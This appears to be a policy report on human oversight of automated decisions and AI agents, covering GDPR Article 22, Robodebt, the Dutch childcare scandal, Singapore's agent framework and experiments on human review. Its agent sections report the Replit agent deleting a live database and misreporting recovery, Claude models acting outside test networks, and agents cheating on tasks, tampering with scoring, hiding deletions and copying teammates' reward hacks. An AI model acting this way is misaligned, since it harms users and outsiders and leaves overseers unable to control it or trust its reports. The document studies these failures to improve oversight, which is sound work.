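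The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that this was enough even if bank staff took part in the process.

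The judgment means that SCHUFA must also comply with Article 22, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. If the court had found that only the bank made a decision, the woman could have asked only the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court's reasoning could also apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers, if the employers reject nearly everyone with a low score.

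The court did not define "draws strongly", and the Mondaq commentary treats its practical meaning as an open question. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low scores. One refuses 990, and the other reads payslips and rent records and refuses 600. The first bank seems to draw strongly on the score, and the second may not. But the refusal rate isn't conclusive, because loan officers who judge carefully may agree with an accurate score most of the time. A more informative measure would be how often the bank lent to applicants whose files contained strong evidence against the score, such as proof that a recorded debt belonged to someone else.

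In February 2025, the court also clarified what an explanation must contain. According to Rijo, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If it claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. An applicant who learns that a three-year-old unpaid phone bill lowered her score can check whether the bill was hers, which a general description of credit scoring would not let her do.

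### What counts as meaningful human involvement

A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone routinely approve automated decisions. The European privacy regulators' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, not token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Workload can make meaningful human review impossible. An official who has to confirm 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, hardly enough to open the file. If she sees only a risk score of 87 out of 100, she also has nothing to check it against, so she cannot exercise her own judgement. An organisation that wants to show that its reviewers make real decisions could record how long they spend on each case, what evidence they open, and how often and why they depart from the software's recommendation.

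A human can be involved in some decisions and absent from others in the same recruitment process. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. She decides which of those 20 people to interview, but the ranking probably determined the outcome for the other 480, since nobody considered them.

The EU AI Act's Article 14 on oversight and Article 27 on fundamental rights will add duties for some of these systems. The GDPR's Article 22 already applies, and it covers simple software as well as AI.

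### Proposals to loosen the rule

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The draft replaced people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when those decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also clarified that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier for a bank to argue that automation was "necessary" even when a loan officer could have decided.

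Member state governments pulled back from part of this. A compromise text from Council of the EU (2026), dated 21 May, restored the right not to be subject to such decisions. Its preamble still provided that a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. In June, the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) recorded that many governments had complained about the lack of an impact assessment, especially for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights.

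The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They can't start negotiating a final text until the European Parliament reaches its own position, expected in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The present Article 22 remains law until an amendment takes effect.

Since 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed significant automated decisions by default, except where they involve sensitive data. An organisation must tell people about such a decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so these safeguards still apply when a person gives it only a token review.

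The British reform moves human involvement from before the decision to after it. This saves work if mistakes affect few people, but it makes protection depend on who complains. If 1,000 people receive a wrong refusal and 5% of them ask for a review, 950 mistakes remain even if every review is perfect. Those who don't ask may include people who are ill, can't read the letter or don't trust the office that sent it.

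### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes the human check and leaves the public to find the errors. The government launched the scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Officials used to investigate mismatches, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under the automated system that started in 2016, recipients had to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't, the software divided their yearly income by 26 and used the result as their income for each fortnight.

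Averaging works for someone with a steady wage but fails for someone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$300, the software calculates an overpayment of A$350 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$4,550 in total, even though she owes nothing.

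The agency had investigated about 20,000 cases a year before the new system, which at its peak sent about 20,000 letters a week. In 2021 the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

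A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts. The commission also found that officials had known of the legal problem before the launch. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law might not allow averaging.

The agency should also have re-evaluated the system after later warnings. By early 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people who had received false debts. In March of that year, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in other cases. The agency neither appealed nor changed the system. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other recipients couldn't use them. The agency did not stop relying on averages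 alone until November 2019, when the Solicitor-General had advised the government that the practice was unlawful and the agency was about to lose a test case.

An agency could have treated the first tribunal ruling as a trigger, since it concerned the method and therefore every debt the method had produced. A threshold based on the number of successful appeals would have been reached later, since most people did not appeal. Some paid because they assumed the government's figures were right.

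### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can get an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of recipients as fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded the whole allowance back. Officials were involved at almost every step. A mother who received €12,000 but paid the nursery €400 less than her required share could owe the full €12,000 instead of a few hundred euros. Families lost their savings and homes, and some were in debt for a decade.

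From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for checking. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they were not told why the model had selected an application. An official who knows only that an application is suspicious will probably look for something wrong with it, and long forms often contain mistakes.

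Better information would not have solved the whole problem, because officials also followed a strict reading of the law under which any shortfall cost parents the entire allowance. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. The authority labelled some parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from a normal repayment plan. Parents who asked officials what they had done wrong often got no answer, and some received court files with pages blacked out. Although officials were involved, parents did not get a fair hearing or prompt correction.

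This authority also received clear warnings. In March 2017 one of its legal advisers wrote that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo. In August the national ombudsman published a report criticizing how the authority had stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used the same childcare agency, and he also recommended compensation. The authority took about two more years to accept that the problem was systemic.

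In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

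Robodebt might have harmed fewer people if officials had kept checking payslips. In the Dutch case, another official with the same instructions would probably have changed little. Somebody needed the power to question the rule and the risk model, and parents needed someone outside the authority to examine their evidence.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating this with Smart Check, a model meant to help decide which welfare applications needed closer investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. The model scored applications on 15 factors, which did not include nationality or gender, and showed how much each factor added to the score. A high score could lead only to an investigation by a caseworker, who would not know the score and would still decide on the application.

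The city also tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. For example, if 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants all fill in their forms correctly, and the model flags 100 of the Dutch applicants and 150 of the foreign ones, its mistakes affect foreign applicants more. The first version was biased in this way against applicants without Dutch nationality. Nationality was not one of the model's inputs, but other factors can serve as a rough substitute for it. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different records in its training data, and the difference then largely disappeared in tests.

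In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It was also worse than in the tests at identifying applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the model and published their findings in 2025. Some people consider the project a responsible experiment because the city looked for bias, measured it in use and stopped. Critics, including representatives of welfare recipients, had opposed the project from the beginning. They thought the city should not score poor people for suspicion, however careful the statistics.

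A short pilot can also suggest a bias that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Suppose a pilot includes 600 women and 700 men with correct applications, and the model wrongly flags 60 of the women and 50 of the men. The rates are 10% and 7.1%, but a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 15 such pilots. After the city cancelled the model, caseworkers again chose whom to investigate, and they may be biased as well. The city would have to measure their errors in the same way to know whether applicants are better off.

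Even so, unlike the Australian and Dutch governments, Amsterdam decided in advance what it would measure and acted on a bad result while the system was still small.

### The US memorandum M-25-21

The White House's Office of Management and Budget gave American federal agencies instructions for such decisions in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes decisions on access to federal benefits and loans, hiring and dismissal, medical diagnosis and many law enforcement purposes. An agency's chief AI officer can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition but has to document why.

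For high-impact uses, the memorandum requires an agency to test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, and then monitor its performance and any harm. The monitoring should detect changes in the system or its surroundings. The agency must also train the people who operate the system and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by a decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum therefore does not require a human to approve each decision, and an agency could satisfy it with good monitoring and an appeals process.

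Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must stop using it until it does. Few rules in other fields are as direct. The EU AI Act's similar duty for providers does not apply yet.

The rule has a large exception. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must track each waiver, reconsider it if conditions change significantly, and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Agencies must also publish a summary. The first ground is reasonable, since shutting down a system that detects dangerous infections could do more harm than running it with an incomplete assessment. The second is easier to abuse, because the more an agency relies on a system, the stronger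 its case for using it without the safeguards, and the officer who decides works for that agency.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law that also covered such decisions by private companies. Its 2024 AI Act applied to systems that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Companies would have had to assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Anyone who received an adverse decision would have been able to learn the main reasons for it, correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer.

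The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the yearly impact assessments and the 90-day rule. Developers still have to tell the companies that use their systems about material updates, but those companies no longer have to reassess the impact each time. After an adverse decision, a person can get an explanation, correct inaccurate data and ask for a meaningful human review to the extent commercially reasonable.

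Those last words could matter a great deal, because a lender that refuses 100,000 small loans a year may argue that it can't afford to review them all. But only the applicants who ask would need a review. If 3% of them ask and each review takes 30 minutes, the lender needs 1,500 hours a year, or about one employee. Repealing the assessment duty weakens re-evaluation more. Appeals can correct individual decisions, but an applicant can't see that an update has doubled the refusal rate for people over sixty, and the new law doesn't require the lender to check for such changes.

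## AI agents that act on computer systems

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files, sending emails or making payments. A company may never recover data that an agent has deleted, whereas a lender can reverse a wrongly refused loan after an appeal. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a shop's website, it may take dozens of separate actions to read the code, change it, test it and put the new version online. Few people would check every action carefully, so somebody has to decide which ones a person must check.

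### Sorting permissions

An agent's permissions determine which files it can read or change, which programs it can run, which accounts it can use and whether it can reach the internet. Permissions are a stronger safeguard than instructions, because an agent can misread or disregard an instruction to leave the customer database alone, but it can't damage a database it has no access to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy deliberately, whatever the model is capable of.

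An organisation can sort permissions by whether someone can reverse the action, how far its effects reach, and whether it involves money, private data or a live system (one that customers or staff are using at the time). For an online shop, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Who feels the effects? | Money, private data or live system? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
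| Search the website's code | Nothing to reverse | Nobody | No | None |
| Edit a test copy of the website | Yes, from the saved history | The programmer | No | Later review |
| Refund a customer €20 | Rarely | One customer | Money | Spending limit |
| Email 5,000 customers | No | 5,000 people | Private data | Approval beforehand |
| Delete customer records | Only with a good backup | Every customer | Private data, live system | No permission at all |

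Reversibility alone would be a poor guide to when human oversight is required. Reading a medical record doesn't alter it, but if a stranger learns its contents, the disclosure can't be undone. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent can leak customer records only if it can both read them and send data out, such as by email. A team that approves these two permissions at different times may not notice that it has created a new risk.

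### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives general advice on this kind of sorting in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the world's first framework specifically for AI agents. IMDA updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

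The framework has four parts. An organisation first assesses the risks and limits them by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and data. It then makes particular people accountable for the agent. It adds technical controls, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Finally, it gives users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

Prior approval belongs to the second part. In the January version, IMDA suggests that organisations set checkpoints for four kinds of action:

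- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual actions, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the agent's task;
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Suppose a travel company's agent looks for flights, books one for €300, emails the customer and then opens the payroll system. The search needs no approval. The booking and the email are irreversible, and opening the payroll system is unusual. The company can list payments and emails in advance, but it can recognise unusual behaviour only if it monitors the agent and knows what the agent normally does.

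If the company followed the list literally, an agent that answers 500 customer emails a day would need 500 approvals a day. The company would probably exempt routine replies and require approval for those that promise money or go to many people. The framework leaves such limits to each organisation, which is reasonable because its advice has to suit very different organisations. It also advises them to audit whether their human oversight works, and a company that approved all 500 emails without reading them would not be following that advice well.

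### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds software from requests in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for people who run software companies, was using it to build an application. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by his own public account, had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his approval. But the software had no way to enforce these instructions. The agent still had permission to alter the live database and could run a destructive command without his confirmation.

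The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. A user who believed this might have given up or overwritten what was left. Overseers therefore need information about the system that does not depend on the agent, such as a log or a list of backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate the database an agent works on during development from the one customers use. It also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change any code. The separation is the most valuable change because it works even if the agent disregards its instructions. Easier recovery helps by making a deletion reversible.

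Users have reported many lesser-known cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as involving destructive actions, and rated about 79% of all the incidents as negligible or minor and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well. The largest category is "overeagerness", which suggests that agents going further than users wanted is a common complaint.

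### Agents on the open internet

An AI agent can affect outsiders even when specialists in testing dangerous models are supervising it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

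AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, its standard practice for such tests. The safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were switched off. The agent was meant to stay within the simulated network, but its permissions allowed it to act far outside it, and no human check stopped the actions before they affected outsiders. AISI published a report on 4 August and no longer enables internet access as standard. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI's models had also taken unauthorised actions online.

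In four other incidents, the testers did not know which permissions they had given Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the exercises and that the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A tester could have found the error before the first run by trying to open an outside website from the test environment.

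Anthropic found these incidents late. It searched about 141,000 records of earlier tests and disclosed three cases on 30 July. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August because the first search had missed a set of records. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which turned up no further cases of similar severity. One person working full time would need about 85 years to review those 9.2 million records at one minute each, so human reviewers at this scale depend on software to choose which records they see.

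### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public data on how people supervise agents in everyday use. It covers Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and about a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on automatic approval.

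People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this to mean that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step (human in the loop) to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong (human on the loop). This is plausible, but the figures are averages for people with similar experience, so they don't show that the people who approve everything are the same people who interrupt. Not all interruptions prevent harm, either. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or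 doing too much. Some people stopped the agent because they already had what they needed.

Among the agents that other companies had built, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, which is a small share but still about 8,000 actions in the sample. About 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human in the loop is probably lower.

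Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve them all, and its mistakes may also be the hardest to notice later.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether someone is in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action, which would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells these agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument fits its data on experienced users. The argument is weaker outside programming, as Anthropic partly recognises. A programmer can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails, whereas an office manager watching an agent pay invoices may notice a mistake only after the payment has gone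 through.

### Approval fatigue and automated screening

When an agent repeatedly asks for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%. The danger is that a user who has approved 50 requests in an hour will also approve one that would delete something important.

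Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that only read or search, and specific commands the user has allowed, run without a check. Edits inside the project's folder also run without a check, because programmers keep a history of changes and can undo them. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

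The classifier looks at the user's request and the agent's next action. It blocks actions that would destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or skip a review and affect other people. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete shared versions of the code, the classifier should block it, because the user may have meant only copies on their own computer.

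A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, then a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

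"Overeager" here means the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised. The second stage reduces wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, so the tool interrupts users far less, but it also more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. A company whose agents work on live systems might prefer the stricter first stage and accept the interruptions.

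The 17% is also uncertain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that employees refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. For the same reason, it can't show how many of the 52 actions a tired user would have approved, and a company needs that comparison if it wants to replace manual approval.

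Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It found that the classifier usually detected the danger in the cases it missed, but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Users would judge this better, since they know what they meant.

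In auto mode, the agent stops and asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session. If nobody is present, the session ends instead. The user therefore gets a few requests that are likely to matter rather than hundreds of mostly unimportant ones.

### Checking fewer actions more carefully

Human reviewers can catch more harmful actions by checking fewer actions. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful. One reviewer checks them all, gets tired and catches 40% of the harmful ones, or 4. Another checks only the 50 that software has ranked as riskiest, which include 8 of the 10 harmful actions, and catches 90% of those, or about 7.

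| Invented example | Checks everything | Checks the 50 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmful actions among them | 10 | 8 |
| Share of those caught | 40% | 90% |
| Harmful actions caught | 4 | about 7 |
| Harmful actions missed | 6 | about 3 |

If both reviewers work for eight hours and twenty minutes, the first, who checks every action, has 30 seconds for each, while the second has ten minutes. About one in six of the actions on the second reviewer's list is harmful, compared with one in a hundred for the first, which should make it easier for the second reviewer to stay alert. The experiments in the next section test how well people catch such errors in practice.

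The second reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions she sees, so she will catch more on average than the tired reviewer's four only if the ranking puts at least five among her 50 actions. She cannot catch the two harmful actions that the software ranked as safe, and one of those might be the deletion of a live database. An organisation can reduce this danger by sending her every irreversible action regardless of rank, plus a small random sample of the rest to find out what the ranking misses.

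### When the model inside an agent changes

A company can replace the model inside an agent without changing the agent's permissions. The agent can still reach the same files and accounts, but it may be much more or less likely to misuse them. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models by how often agents running on them cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

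Cheating here includes tampering with the system that scores the work and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case where an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
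|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Both Claude Opus models come from the same company and have almost the same name, but the older one cheated more than three times as often. A company that moved from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Hydrogen would be using a model that cheated 23 times as often in these tests. Permissions that were acceptable for the first model might be too broad for the second. Replacing the model should therefore trigger a re-evaluation, even though it is unclear whether the EU AI Act would always treat the change as a substantial modification.

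The rates are too rough to be the only basis for choosing a model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly due to chance. The rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios and don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular office. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Large differences, such as the one between the two Gemini 4 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are still a good reason to test before switching models.

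An upgrade can also reduce one risk while increasing another. The tracker includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test but cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably choose a different model from a company whose agent works only on the company's own code.

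A new model can weaken human review even if it makes no more mistakes than the old one. Suppose the new model in the invented example still takes 10 harmful actions in 1,000, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and the screening model puts only four of them on the reviewer's list of 50. She now catches three or four instead of seven. Replacing the screening model can have the same effect. Users' trust is also based on the old model's behaviour. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of unsupervised work in Claude Code grew steadily through several model releases, which gives little sign that users became more cautious when the model changed.

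Before switching models, a company can run the new model on a copy of its systems and compare its actions with the old model's. It should check how the agent completed each task as well as whether it did, because a model that cheats can appear more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. For the first few weeks after the switch, the company could also require approval for actions the old model was allowed to take alone.

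Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, which could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. The rate was 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt.

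Agents also carried the habit over to new work. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A company that tested one agent and then deploys 50 with a shared record should therefore reassess the risk, even if the model and the agents' permissions are unchanged. When its reviewers catch a cheat, they should also remove it from the shared record and check the work of any agent that has already seen it.

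## Experiments on whether human overseers catch AI errors

Many safeguards in hospitals, banks and public offices depend on somebody noticing that an AI output is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, usually by giving them AI advice that contains errors and comparing their decisions with those of people who had better advice or none. The results are discouraging on average, but they depend heavily on whether the person is better at the task than the system.

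### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well a task was done by people alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI output.

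The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into a common unit, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The effect size *g* includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

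| Human–AI combination compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice helped people, but adding a person to a system that was already better than people made the results worse. For example, when participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI advice 69%. When they had to identify birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with AI advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

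These averages are weak evidence about rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the one payment that would bankrupt a customer. Comparing a human and AI together with the better of the two alone is also a demanding test of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, where the combination beats both. An organisation may need only the first or second. But the experiments undermine the common assumption that human approval makes an accurate system more accurate.

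Stronger models have not changed the pattern so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

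In one trial, doctors gained almost nothing from access to an AI system that outperformed them on the test cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let some of them use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

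### Professionals given discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. To simulate work, the participants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well.

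In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned them to have no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

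The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men with similar qualifications. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove their existing nationality bias.

Automation bias does not explain this well, because the professionals often ignored the AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. They often overrode both systems, but not because the advice was unfair, so a high override rate is poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors.

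Participants were randomly assigned, so the type of AI probably caused the differences between the groups. How far the results apply to a real personnel department is less clear, because a bad choice there costs more than a few euros and the law forbids discrimination. The generic AI was also more accurate, at about 91% versus 85%, so someone who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. In later interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

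### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

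Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval about 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

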